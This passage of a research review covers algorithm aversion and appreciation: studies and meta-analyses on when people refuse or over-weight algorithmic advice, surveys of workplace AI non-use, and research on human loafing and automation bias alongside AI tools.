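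The argument depends mostly on whether people have reasons to refuse algorithmic advice that greater accuracy wouldn't address, and several seem plausible. A patient may never have agreed to let software read her scan. A defendant may want the decision to come from someone who can answer for it. A translator may expect the program to take his job. Fairness objections vary: a more accurate hiring program would resolve the complaint that it makes more mistakes about older applicants, but not the complaint that it considers age at all.

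A plain dislike of machines may also survive the evidence, but it is not an argument that the advice should count for nothing.

Critics can reply that people who distrust an algorithm will always find a principle to justify their distrust, because saying that a person should decide sounds better than admitting that they have never looked at the software's record. One way to test this is to see whether people apply the principle consistently. If a doctor rejects software because it cannot explain itself but follows a senior colleague's unexplained hunches, the doctor has some other objection to the software.

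*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* asked representative samples of Americans whether they opposed AI and what would change their minds. Between 6% and 44% opposed it outright, depending on the application. Most of these opponents said that good consequences would not change their view, that a little AI use was as objectionable as a lot, and that their objection applied everywhere. An earlier version of the paper found that most opponents of legal AI, AI art and AI companions disregarded the possible risks and benefits. Many opponents therefore seem to refuse AI regardless of its accuracy, although people may misjudge how they would react to evidence they have not seen.

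Other results from the study support the critics. People's moral attitudes to the different applications fitted a single underlying factor, which suggests a general feeling about AI, since a worry about accountability in court should have little to do with AI art. People with moral objections also usually defended them in practical terms, whereas the critics expect people to present distrust as a moral principle. Answering the practical complaints would probably not have won these people over, because their underlying objection was moral.

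The researchers invited participants back 75 and 573 days later for a task in which using AI was to their advantage. Participants whose earlier moralization score was one standard deviation higher used AI 42% less. The attitude therefore predicted behavior, but moral conviction may not have caused it, since doubts about AI's accuracy could have both raised the score and reduced AI use.

Ignoring consequences is sometimes reasonable, as when a juror turns down a bribe without asking how large it is. In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) grants that moral opposition to AI could be reasonable in this way, but asks whether it is, given what we know about AI and about how people come to moralize things.

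### A clinician who ignores every alert

Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop responding to warnings after too many false ones. Even fairly accurate software can cause this fatigue when it looks for a rare condition.

Suppose a program warns a hospital doctor about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of 1,000 patients, 20 will develop it. The program flags 16 of them, and wrongly flags 98 of the other 980. It is right about 898 of the 1,000 patients, but only 16 of its 114 alerts, about one in seven, are correct. After 50 alerts, the doctor has probably answered more than 40 false alarms, so she stops looking at the alerts.

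Whether ignoring the alerts is a mistake depends on how many of the 16 patients she would have caught anyway. If each check takes five minutes, answering every alert takes nine and a half hours. If she would have caught only six patients on her own, answering the alerts catches ten more, at less than an hour each, so ignoring them is a serious mistake. If she would have caught 15, those hours help only one more patient and leave her less time for everyone else, so ignoring the alerts is much easier to justify.

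Evidence of accuracy could change her mind. The hospital might set the program to give fewer warnings, so that it flags 14 of the 20 sepsis patients and only 20 of the others. It would miss two more cases than before, but 14 of its 34 alerts would be correct. If she then starts using it again, she had refused it because it was inaccurate. Her refusal may not have been aversion, since her low opinion of the alerts was correct.

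However, a doctor who no longer opens the alerts will not notice that they have improved, so she may keep ignoring them after her reason for doing so is gone. The hospital would have to show her their new record, perhaps with a list of patients whose alerts she dismissed and who turned out to have sepsis.

### A judge who will not look at a risk score

A risk score uses facts such as age and criminal record to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) examines judges' resistance to a tool that predicts reoffending. Judges' motives for resisting can be hard to separate. For example, Sunstein and Gaffe list bail decisions under both moral or emotional qualms about algorithms and high confidence in the human decision-maker.

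A judge might refuse to consult an algorithm's score purely on principle, because she believes that a person who can answer for the decision should decide whether someone goes to jail. That principle alone does not justify ignoring the score, because she would still make the decision after reading it. She needs a further reason, such as a belief that she could not put the number out of her mind once she had seen it, or that no defendant should face a claim he cannot challenge.

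To test the judge's worry that scores would sway her own judgment, researchers could give judges old cases, some with deliberately wrong scores, and measure how much the scores changed their decisions. If judges used the accurate scores and overrode the wrong ones, she would no longer have that reason to avoid looking at them. Evidence of accuracy would not address her worry about defendants, but publishing the formula and letting the defense dispute the inputs might.

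A judge might also object to judging a defendant by what similar people have done. This objection is stronger in sentencing than in bail. A sentence is at least partly punishment for a past act, and a forecast has no bearing on how bad that act was. A bail decision requires predicting whether the defendant will flee, so a judge who refuses the score still has to predict, and she will draw on her memory of earlier defendants. To be consistent, she would also have to refuse a probation officer's estimate based on the same facts. If she accepts it, her objection is to the algorithm, and she owes the defendant an explanation for treating the two estimates differently.

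The judge's refusal to consult the score can therefore be right in sentencing. In bail decisions it is probably a mistake, unless the score would sway her too much or the defense has no way to contest it. If consulting the score would spare 30 people a year from needless detention, she has to be willing to say that her principle, even if sound, justifies detaining them.

### An employee who fears for the job

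A translator who avoids a translation program because it might replace him has more to fear as the program improves, so evidence of its accuracy could make him more determined to refuse it. He may think highly of the program, and it would be wrong to call him extremely distrustful. Of the three cases, his fits the 2022 scale worst.

An employee who refuses algorithmic advice to protect his job could change his mind if he got a credible promise of job security or saw evidence that refusing does not protect his job. One employee's refusal rarely stops an employer from adopting a tool, and it may make him look slow beside colleagues who use it. In that case, refusing works against his own goal. A whole workforce that refuses together has more bargaining power. An employee also has a stronger reason to refuse if the company will use his corrections to train his replacement.

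Fear of replacement does not seem to be the main reason people avoid AI at work. O'Brien and Sanders (2026) describe it as a lesser reason in *‘I don’t need help’*, their report on a February 2026 Gallup survey of US employees. In that survey, 18% thought it at least somewhat likely that new technology would eliminate their job within five years, up from 15% in 2025. The figure was 23% among employees of companies that had adopted AI.

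People can also use a tool they fear. One social worker O'Brien and Sanders interviewed expects AI to replace him soon, but regularly uses it to find services for his patients. A contract administrator uses AI every week for mundane tasks but makes her own slides, because she spent time learning to make them well.

### When the algorithm watches instead of advising

Employees may have another reason to resist a system if it also reports on their work. Four experiments in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) compared reactions to monitoring by algorithms and by people. They are only indirect evidence about advice, because people can usually ignore an adviser but not a monitor.

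In the first study, 107 people recalled one time when AI had monitored and evaluated them and one time when a person had. They remembered feeling less autonomy with AI (2.81 versus 3.32 on a seven-point scale) and more desire to resist (3.54 versus 2.93).

In the second experiment, 157 students brainstormed theme park ideas on a video call. Some believed that an AI was monitoring them, but the "AI Technology Feed" on their screens was an account the researchers had set up. A research assistant monitored the others. After three minutes, both groups received a message that they were not producing enough ideas. When the students later worked alone, the AI group came up with 6.07 ideas on average, compared with 8.37 for the other group. When asked for feedback, 30.9% of the AI group criticized the monitoring, compared with 6.6% of the other group.

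The human assistant had delivered the message in person, while the AI's message was written, which could explain some of the gap. A third experiment, with 117 participants, used written messages and a constant on-screen presence for both. The gaps shrank but remained. Participants monitored by the AI produced an average of 6.18 ideas, compared with 7.74 for those monitored by the human, and 11.7% of them criticized the monitoring, while nobody in the other group did. Lower feelings of autonomy statistically accounted for the extra criticism but not for the lower number of ideas. Schlund and Zitek count the lower output as resistance, but the students may just have found the AI stressful or distracting.

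The fourth experiment asked 814 people to imagine working in a call center where an algorithm or a person analyzed some of their calls. When the purpose was to evaluate them, their intention to quit averaged 5.20 out of 7 under the algorithm and 4.92 under the person, a difference that could be due to chance. When the purpose was to help them improve, the averages were 4.34 and 4.55, again with no clear difference. The purpose of the analysis mattered more to their intention to quit than whether an algorithm or a person carried it out. An employee might similarly accept a tool's advice if she knew her manager would never see how often she needed it.

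Unclear rules can also make people react differently to machines. In *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025) had participants privately see a number and report it, paid them according to their report, and fined them if a check caught them lying. Participants exaggerated by similar amounts to human and machine checkers when the checking rules were clear, but exaggerated more to the machine when the rules were ambiguous. These results do not suggest a fixed hostility to machines, but they too concern checking rather than advice.

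### How many people refuse, and why

Many people who don't use AI have not refused it. Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) reports Gallup's finding that 52% of US workers used AI in their jobs in the second quarter of 2026. The other 48% include people who have no access to it or no use for it.

*Digital self-Efficacy as a foundation for a generative AI usage framework* (2026) divides 265 university teachers into three groups. About 36% used generative AI, and 41% did not use it because of practical reasons such as lack of time or training. The remaining 23% had deliberately chosen not to use it, some because they saw no benefit or doubted its reliability, and others because they had ethical or ideological objections.

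Gallup's February survey covered 23,717 US employees. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* compares the reasons people gave for rarely or never using the AI available to them at work. They could give more than one reason.

| Reason | Non-users | Infrequent users |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer to keep working as they do now | 46% | 36% |
| Concerned about data privacy, security or compliance | 43% | 38% |
| Ethically opposed to using AI | 43% | 25% |
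| Do not believe AI can help with their work | 39% | 22% |

Ethical opposition was much more common among non-users, but a quarter of the infrequent users used AI despite reporting it. According to O'Brien and Sanders, only about a quarter of the non-users said they had tried AI at work and found it unhelpful. Therefore, at least a third of those who doubted that AI could help had not formed that view by trying it at work.

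Reasons for refusing AI vary by profession. In *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025), the 38 non-users mostly cited a lack of skills or time (23%), no need for the tools (21%) or poor capabilities and output (19%). Fewer than 10% cited privacy and ethics. Other people also influence the decision. The consultancy Gartner (2025) surveyed 2,986 employees and found that 37% did not use the AI available to them because their co-workers did not. In *Relief or displacement?* (2025), a substitute teacher recalled students saying "You're cheating" when they saw ChatGPT on the screen.

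Surveys do not always separate objections of principle from doubts about accuracy. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) grouped the ethical reasons scientists who program gave for avoiding AI. The most common were environmental harm (25 mentions) and the practices of AI companies (24). Another 13 expressed general mistrust, but one of these comments, that AI "has serious limitations", is about quality.

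An Italian survey in *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) asked 373 people who did not use AI chatbots what would make them start. Of these, 222 had chosen not to use chatbots because they preferred to do without or saw no use for them. The other 151 did not know about chatbots or could not use them. Both groups wanted guarantees of privacy and reliability. Among those who had chosen not to use chatbots, only 32% said they had no interest at all in using them in the future.

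## Algorithm appreciation, and which way people lean overall

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) tested how people treat AI advice once they receive it, which surveys of people who avoid AI do not show. Participants saw identical advice under different labels and gave it more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm, the reverse of algorithm aversion.

### Identical advice, two labels

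In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received an estimate of 163 pounds as advice, and guessed again. Some read that 163 pounds was the average estimate of people in an earlier experiment. The others read that an algorithm had calculated it from earlier participants' estimates. Both descriptions were true, because taking an average is a simple algorithm. The advice was within a pound of the man's actual weight, 164 pounds. The average weight of advice was 0.30 under the human label and 0.45 under the algorithm label.

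The researchers then tried tasks that depend more on taste. In one, participants forecast where songs would place on the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly US chart. In another, they read about a woman named Julia or a man named Mike, looked at a photograph of a possible date, and predicted how attractive, funny and enjoyable Julia or Mike would find that person. In every case, participants gave advice more weight when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm.

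| Task | Participants | Weight under human label | Weight under algorithm label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man's weight | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Song's chart position | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Man's weight, with one other participant as the human adviser | 102 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Logg and colleagues asked 119 academic researchers to predict the matchmaking result. Accurate predictions improved their chances of winning a $100 bonus. On average, the researchers expected people to give the human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's, but people gave the algorithm's advice 0.12 more weight.

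People were less keen on the algorithm when the alternative was their own judgment. In another experiment, 403 people prepared to rank a US state by its number of departing airline passengers, a task from the 2015 aversion studies, and chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. In the group choosing between a model and another participant, 88% chose the model, compared with 66% in the group choosing between the model and themselves. Both groups were about equally confident in the model, but people thought more highly of their own estimates than of a stranger's. Some apparent algorithm aversion may therefore be what *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it* calls advice aversion, a general tendency to trust one's own judgment over other people's. Participants may also have favored the model because they read that it was "sophisticated" and "put together by thoughtful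 analysts", while the human alternative was just another participant.

Experts showed less algorithm appreciation than laypeople. Logg and colleagues gave 301 laypeople and 70 US national security professionals the photograph task and three forecasting questions, about Tesla's sales, sanctions over a cyber attack, and Brexit. The laypeople gave more weight to advice when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to advice under either label, so they were not averse to algorithms in particular. When the advice was labeled as an algorithm's, the laypeople's forecasts were more accurate than the professionals'.

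This is limited evidence that expertise makes people worse at using algorithms. There were only three forecasts, and the advice on one was poor, giving a 12% chance of sanctions that a government then imposed in the last days of 2016. The two groups also differed in ways other than expertise. For example, 67 of the 70 professionals were men, compared with about half of the laypeople.

### Why appreciation is not over-reliance

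Appreciation means favoring an algorithm's advice over a person's, while over-reliance means following advice that is wrong. Someone can prefer the algorithm's advice and still give it far too little weight. Logg and colleagues found this in a further experiment with 671 people, who learned more about where the advice came from. The human advice was the guess of one person picked at random from a group of 314, while the algorithm's advice drew on all 314 guesses.

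The best weight for each can be worked out in the same way as for the jar of sweets. Suppose that each person's guess has a typical error of 20 and that different people's errors are unrelated. A stranger's guess is then as good as one's own, so it deserves a weight of 0.5. The average of 314 guesses has a typical error of only 20 / √314, or about 1.1, so it deserves a weight of

20² / (20² + 1.1²) = 0.997

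People should therefore have abandoned their own guesses and adopted the algorithm's. They did show algorithm appreciation, giving the algorithm a weight of 0.34 and the stranger 0.24, but they underused the algorithm's advice far more. Its weight was 0.66 too low, while the stranger's was 0.26 too low. With the errors assumed here, their final guesses would be off by about 16 after the stranger's advice and 13 after the algorithm's. The best weights would reduce those errors to about 14 and 1.

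The calculation would be different for someone who knew more than the crowd, but few people have special knowledge about the weight of a man in a photograph. The participants' preference for advice labeled as coming from an algorithm made them more accurate in the first experiment because the advice was nearly perfect, but it would have made them less accurate if the advice had been worse than their own guesses.

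The label "algorithm" may have worked as a hint about quality. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pools 129 datasets from 17,296 people. On average, people moved their estimates 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, and 48% when it suggested high quality. In most of Logg and colleagues' experiments, changing the label from "people" to "algorithm" had nearly as large an effect. Giving algorithms this extra weight makes sense only if they really do give better advice on the task.

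### When people can see the adviser's record

Logg and colleagues' participants never learned how well the algorithm had performed in the past, which resolves much of the apparent conflict with the aversion experiments. Most people who rejected the model in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies had just seen it make mistakes, and people who had not seen its forecasts were more willing to bet on it. Many people may therefore start out well disposed toward an algorithm and become averse when they see its errors.

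Errors do not always put people off, however. Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 study by J. J. Dijkstra in which people still preferred a computer's advice to a human's after seeing the computer err. *Algorithmic versus Human Advice* (You, Yang and Li, 2022) compared identical advice from algorithms and people in five experiments. Participants generally followed the algorithm more, but the effect depended on whether and how the researchers showed the adviser's past performance.

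The difference from the 2015 results may arise partly because choosing the model in those studies usually meant abandoning one's own judgment. The study by You and colleagues let participants move partway toward the advice, which is an easier way to use an adviser with a mixed record.

In many real decisions, people never see such a record. Forecasts of the economy or the climate can take years to test, and an employer who rejects an applicant on an algorithm's advice does not find out how well that applicant would have done. Logg and colleagues' experiments are a better guide to these decisions than experiments with immediate feedback.

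### What the meta-analyses found

When asked to choose between a human and an algorithm, participants in *In Praise of Computation* (2025) split about equally across a range of settings. Many moved toward the algorithm once they learned something about it, but many others did not.

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, give a broader picture. The studies measure different things, such as weight of advice, ratings of trust and willingness to use a service. To combine them, researchers convert each result into an effect size called d:

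d = (average response to AI − average response to humans) / standard deviation

The value of d is positive when people favored the AI and negative when they favored the human. In Logg and colleagues' first experiment, people gave the advice an average weight of 0.45 when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labeled as coming from a human. The standard deviation was about 0.36, so d was 0.15 / 0.36, or 0.42. If responses follow a bell curve, the typical person who saw the algorithm label gave the advice more weight than 66% of the people who saw the human label.

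In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) pooled 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose a capability-personalization account, in which people appreciate AI only if it seems more capable than humans at the task and the decision does not seem to need tailoring to the individual. In settings that met both conditions, the average d was 0.27, meaning the typical response to AI was more favorable than 61% of responses to humans. In the other settings, the average d was −0.50, and the typical response to AI was more favorable than only 31% of responses to humans.

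In a supplementary analysis that leaves out eight extreme results, Qin and colleagues give a separate average for each combination of the two conditions:

| | Personalization seems unnecessary | Personalization seems necessary |
|---|---|---|
| **AI seems more capable than humans** | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| **AI does not seem more capable** | −0.47 | −0.36 |

Neither condition was enough on its own. Qin and colleagues also tested whether people appreciate AI for analytical tasks and dislike it for emotional ones, but the type of task did not predict appreciation.

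The account describes averages, so individual results can go the other way. Even where it predicts appreciation, results varied so much that roughly one new study in five should find aversion. Logg and colleagues' matchmaking task looks like an exception in the opposite direction, since people preferred the algorithm's advice about a very personal matter. It is unsurprising that people prefer the adviser they think is more capable. The account does not show whether they judge capability correctly, so it cannot show whether their preference is a mistake.

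Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants and found a mild aversion to AI on average (d = −0.21). This means the typical response to AI is more favorable than 42% of responses to humans, where 50% would mean no difference. But the results varied so much that about a third of such comparisons should favor the AI.

Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, found a slightly smaller aversion of −0.15 across 287 effect sizes from about 119,000 people. They asked whether people accept AI as a tool, judging it by its usefulness, or as an agent, judging it partly as they would a person. The two views sometimes predict opposite results. For example, a tool that can do many jobs is convenient, but someone who needs a divorce lawyer would usually prefer a specialist.

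The results support parts of both views. After adjusting for other differences between the studies, acceptance was 0.28 higher for general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT than for specialized systems, which fits the tool view. It was 0.34 lower for AI that carries out a task itself than for AI that only gives advice, which fits the agent view, in which people worry about losing control to a machine that acts on its own. Making the AI more human-like reduced acceptance by 0.38, while making it more capable than humans raised it by 0.48. Acceptance also seemed higher when the AI cost money, but only eight results involved a cost, and the finding depended largely on a few of them.

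### Why the averages differ

The first two of these meta-analyses agree more than their headline figures suggest. The four averages in the table above, weighted by the number of results behind each, combine to about −0.23, close to Zehnle and colleagues' −0.21. Only about a quarter of those results came from settings where AI seemed more capable and personalization seemed unnecessary. An overall average depends heavily on which situations researchers choose to study. If they had run more studies of weather forecasts and fewer of medical diagnosis, the average could have been positive without any change in people's attitudes.

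The data that Zehnle and colleagues collected show how much the comparison matters:

| What the study compared | Effect sizes | Average d |
|---|---|---|
| AI with a human expert | 355 | −0.27 |
| AI with a human who is not an expert | 83 | 0.01 |
| AI with extensive autonomy | 351 | −0.28 |
| AI with limited autonomy | 86 | −0.05 |
| AI that performs worse than the human | 28 | −0.53 |
| AI that performs equally well | 102 | −0.23 |
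| AI that performs better | 35 | −0.11 |

Some of the disagreement with Logg and colleagues comes from whom the algorithm was compared with, which in their studies was mostly other laypeople. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, people preferred human experts to algorithms but showed no preference between algorithms and non-experts. Logg and colleagues also suggest that people may value human experts more than algorithms. A patient who chooses a doctor over a computer may be choosing expertise, and might choose the computer over a neighbor.

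Autonomy matters because many of the studies were not about advice. When the AI had limited autonomy, the average preference was indistinguishable from zero. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that people accept AI more readily as an adviser. Two even larger meta-analyses mainly concern AI that replaces a person. *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026) pooled 943 effect sizes on customers' responses to robots, chatbots and algorithms. *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (Miederer, 2026) used 1,191 effect sizes and examined whether a task's risks affect customers' less favorable view of automated agents. A customer who dislikes dealing with a chatbot instead of an employee might still welcome a chatbot's advice.

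The rows on performance are the most relevant to whether people are making a mistake. Preferring a human who does better is sensible. Preferring a human when the AI is equally good is aversion in the strict sense, and that preference was about as large as the overall average. When the AI was better, the preference for the human was small enough to be due to chance, but that result rests on only 35 effect sizes. For 275 of the 440 effect sizes, participants had no information about how the AI's performance compared with the human's, so a preference for the human might be a prejudice or a reasonable guess. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, points out that use or acceptance of AI does not show whether relying on it was justified.

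Most of the evidence also concerns what people say, and attitudes often differ from behavior. Only 67 of Zehnle and colleagues' 440 effect sizes came from measures of actual behavior. Li and colleagues count 160 of their 287 as behavioral, but that count includes intentions to use AI, and 280 of the 287 came from hypothetical scenarios.

The meta-analyses also disagree about how behavior differs from attitudes. Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation in attitudes than in behavior. Li and colleagues found similar averages for attitudes (−0.12) and behavior (−0.17), but lower acceptance in behavior after adjusting for other differences. Zehnle and colleagues conclude that aversion shrinks as studies become more realistic, but their separate comparisons support this only weakly. Effects averaged −0.14 for actual behavior and −0.23 for other measures, and −0.16 when participants had something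 at stake and −0.22 when they did not. Either difference could be due to chance. The 21 effect sizes from field settings averaged −0.25, slightly more averse than the rest.

Findings on robots also conflict. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for physical robots than for algorithms without a body, while Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded worst to robots, with an average d of −0.83. That average comes from only 13 effect sizes, so it could change a lot as more studies appear.

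### Has aversion faded?

Resistance to AI seems to have declined. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, the average d was −0.42 for studies published from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 for those published from 2020 onward. For judgments of AI's competence and performance, it rose from −0.31 to 0.02, which indicates no aversion. Feelings about AI improved even more, from −0.60 to −0.17, but remained somewhat negative, as did behavioral responses (−0.19). People may come to regard an AI system as competent before they are comfortable using it.

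Li and colleagues found a similar trend. After adjusting for other differences, acceptance rose by 0.02 for each later year of publication. Over a decade that adds up to 0.2, more than the average aversion they measured.

*Not all AI is created equal*, an article about the research published by Esade, Valenzuela's business school, says that resistance has fallen especially since 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. The meta-analysis is weak evidence for that date because it covers studies published between 2002 and 2023, and experiments usually take place well before publication. Qin and colleagues' list of studies stops at 2022. The decline may have begun before most people had used a chatbot, and the pooled results cannot show how much further it has gone.

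The studies also do not follow the same people over time. Recent ones covered different systems and tasks from earlier ones, so some of the apparent change in attitudes could reflect better AI or a different choice of tasks. If people have become less averse because AI has improved, their earlier aversion may have been partly justified.

### Advice from language models

The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarizes a meta-analysis that tries to explain conflicting results about advice from generative AI, such as chatbots. The meta-analysis separates studies of bystanders, who evaluate advice without having to act on it, from studies of decision-makers, who must choose whether to accept it. Bystanders showed no significant preference for human or AI content, while decision-makers generally preferred human advice. For instance, people rated AI-generated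 health plans as highly as human ones when they did not have to follow them, but were more likely to adopt a plan from a human.

Antoniou's finding that people did not favor human answers to economic questions fits this pattern, because they only had to evaluate the answers. Logg and colleagues' results don't seem to fit, since their participants changed their own estimates and still favored the algorithm. A possible explanation is the meta-analysis's finding that decision-makers' preference for human advice was weaker when the decision felt remote, for example because it had little personal relevance. Guessing a stranger's weight affects the guesser's own life much less than choosing a health plan.

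A preference for human advice may also have little effect on how much people change their views after reading an AI's advice, as in the cross-cultural study of moral advisers cited by Everett and colleagues. Someone who would choose a human adviser may still be strongly influenced by a chatbot when that is what is available.

Li and colleagues' finding that people are more willing to accept general-purpose AI than specialized AI is also relevant to language models, but the evidence is weak. Only 37 of their effect sizes involved general-purpose systems. Before adjusting for other differences between the studies, the advantage was 0.06 and could easily have been due to chance.

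Irlenbusch's survey, which covers experiments up to 2026, finds neither a general aversion to AI nor a general appreciation of it. People sometimes reject useful AI because they cannot see how it works or want to stay in control, and sometimes rely on AI that performs badly. Irlenbusch notes that, unlike earlier prediction tools, language models are interactive, fluent and human-like. These features could make advice more persuasive without making it more accurate. For example, a chatbot can give reasons and answer objections, while a forecasting formula gives only a number.

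People also differ in how they respond to AI advice. In *Who Listens to AI?*, Shu, Jia and He (2026) studied how people's attachment styles, their habitual ways of relating to others, affect their use of AI advice. They warn that people with high attachment anxiety, who tend to worry about rejection, may appreciate algorithms irrationally and adopt wrong suggestions. An average response near zero could therefore hide some people who discount good advice and others who accept bad advice.

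## Loafing: doing less because the machine is working too

People may accept bad advice because they think highly of the adviser, or because they have put too little work into the task to notice the mistake. Psychologists studied this lack of effort in groups, which they call social loafing, long before anyone applied the idea to AI. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) cites experiments in which people clapped more quietly, or pulled less hard on a rope, in a group than alone.

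Social loafing is especially a problem when an organization has two people do the same job for safety, as when two nurses calculate the same drug dose. If one inspector catches 70% of faults and a second, equally good inspector works independently, together they catch 1 − 0.3² = 91%. But if each makes less effort because the other is there, and so catches only 50%, together they catch 1 − 0.5² = 75%, only 5 percentage points more than one inspector working properly. Cymek describes an experiment in which people cross-checked the decisions of an automated chemical plant, either alone or in pairs. Members of the pairs checked so much less that the two together checked about as many decisions as one person working alone.

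Loafing here means only that people reduce their own effort and checking because the AI is doing the task too. Inuwa-Dutse and colleagues describe algorithmic loafing as mindlessly following the machine, which combines low effort with agreement, but someone can also skim a file and then reject the machine's advice.

### Four habits that look alike

Loafing is easy to confuse with automation complacency, automation bias and cognitive offloading. Suppose a radiologist uses software that searches chest X-rays for suspicious spots, measures them and labels each one harmless or dangerous. She could show all four habits in one morning:

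| Habit | What the radiologist does | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Loafing | Searches the lungs for one minute instead of the two she would take alone, because the software searches them too | Compare her effort with and without the software |
| Automation complacency | Stops looking at the panel that shows whether the software has analyzed every image, and misses a failure | Compare how often she looks with how often the job requires it |
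| Automation bias | Accepts the label "harmless" instead of comparing the spot with last year's X-ray | Show her a wrong label that last year's X-ray contradicts |
| Cognitive offloading | Lets the software measure each spot, then decides for herself what the size means | Record which subtasks she hands over and which decisions she keeps |

Offloading is often sensible. *Offloading under cognitive load* (Wahn, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a driver who lets a navigation app find the route and concentrates on the traffic. The driver hands over a defined part of the job and stays in charge of the rest. By contrast, the radiologist who searches for one minute instead of two has not decided which part of the lungs to leave to the software.

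Loafing is one of several possible causes of automation bias. Nguyen, Tulabandhula and Watson-Manheim (2023), in *User Friendly and Adaptable Discriminative AI*, cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey for three causes: mental shortcuts, a belief that the machine is superior, and reduced effort when several parties do the same work. A radiologist might search a scan for as long as she would without the software and still accept its wrong label because she thinks it is more accurate than she is. The scale proposed by Zerilli and colleagues does not distinguish these cases, since it defines loafing as extreme complacency or bias. The distinction matters to a hospital because telling the radiologist to work harder will not help if she is already working hard.

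### Why effort falls

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) summarizes research showing that people loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what, when their work overlaps with their partner's and when their partner performs well. All three conditions are common when people work with AI. A hospital can see that a report is correct, but not whether the radiologist found the tumor herself or copied the software's finding. If the software has already searched the X-ray, her own search mostly repeats its work. And if one X-ray in 100 shows a tumor and the software finds 95% of tumors, she can catch a tumor it missed in only one X-ray in 2,000.

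Seeing a good partner's results seems to reduce effort more than just knowing the partner exists. Cymek describes experiments in which two inspectors, one after the other, checked quality in chemical production. Second inspectors who saw the ratings of a highly reliable partner checked far less than people working alone, while those who saw no ratings did not loaf. In another experiment, people checking a document spent less time and missed more errors if a highly reliable person had checked it first, but not if the first person was less reliable. AI advice is usually visible and often right, like the partners' work in the cases where people loafed.

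Delegating to an AI is also socially easier than delegating to a colleague because, as *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) points out, people have no relationship or standing to protect with it. The paper also cites experiments in which people put in less effort when the AI's predictions were confident.

People may also stop early if they cannot tell how much better they could do. In *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices* (2023), participants generally made worse choices with an AI helper than alone. The decline came mainly from people who saw the task in terms of losses. They put in much less effort when they had the helper. The only participants who did not significantly cut their effort saw the task in terms of gains and knew the value of the best possible choice.

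Inuwa-Dutse and colleagues ran an experiment with 239 people and eight conditions, set in criminal justice, to test their idea that a run of correct answers from an AI causes loafing. Different kinds of transparency, such as explanations or approval by an outside person, typically made no difference to overall accuracy. But when the machine was wrong, participants who saw only explanations were better at overriding it, while those in whom the researchers had induced loafing did poorly. Average accuracy can therefore hide the fact that people are checking less if the machine is usually right.

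Working with other people can also make users check AI output less. *Less Deliberate in Teams* (2026) compared how students used language models in individual and team assignments. The share who did nothing to verify the output was 25 percentage points higher in team assignments, at 32.6%, and was 61.4% in the first team project. Some students may have left the checking to a teammate, which is a sensible division of labor if the teammate did it, but not if everyone assumed someone else would.

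### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

*Lean back or lean in?* tested whether people loaf when their partner is a robot. Its 42 participants, all students, searched 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. The images were blurred except inside a small square that participants moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board people examined and for how long.

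One group worked alone. The other received boards on which a robot arm had supposedly marked the defects, and looked for any mistakes it had made. The robot only appeared to inspect the boards. The marks correctly showed all 72 defects in the first 240 images, but missed five of the 24 defects in the last 80.

The robot's partners searched about as much as people working alone, although Cymek and colleagues had expected them to search less. On average, both groups uncovered about 90% of each image and sped up from about 19 seconds per image to about 11. Both also said afterward that they had put in a lot of effort. Yet the robot's partners found an average of only 3.3 of the five unmarked defects, compared with 4.2 for people working alone.

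The researchers suggest that people working with the robot looked at the boards without paying full attention. They cite a study of airline pilots, most of whom scanned the display showing the autopilot's mode but did not notice that it was wrong for the situation. If this explanation is right, time spent looking is a poor measure of loafing, and people who loaf may not realize it.

Another possibility is that the unmarked defects were too rare. Cymek describes a "low-prevalence effect", in which people searching for rare targets often miss them, even without a partner to rely on. By the last block of images, people working alone had spent about an hour finding defects. People working with the robot had not yet seen an unmarked one, so they had less practice at finding defects and less reason to expect any that were unmarked. A third group, working alone on boards with only five defects in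 total, would show how much of the gap came from having a partner.

The gap is also uncertain. The paper gives a 2.9% probability of a difference this large arising by chance, but this appears to count only differences in the predicted direction. Counting both directions would raise it to about 6%. In an earlier experiment that Cymek and colleagues describe, people filled gift bags with cotton balls, working alone or with a human or robot partner, and their output did not differ between these conditions.

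### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, argues that a more accurate AI can lead to worse decisions because people put in less effort. His mathematical model describes a recruiter deciding whether to interview a candidate. The AI gives each candidate a score s between 0 and 1, and good candidates tend to score higher. If half of all candidates are good, the probability that a candidate with score s is good is

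s^(a−1) / (s^(a−1) + (1 − s)^(a−1))

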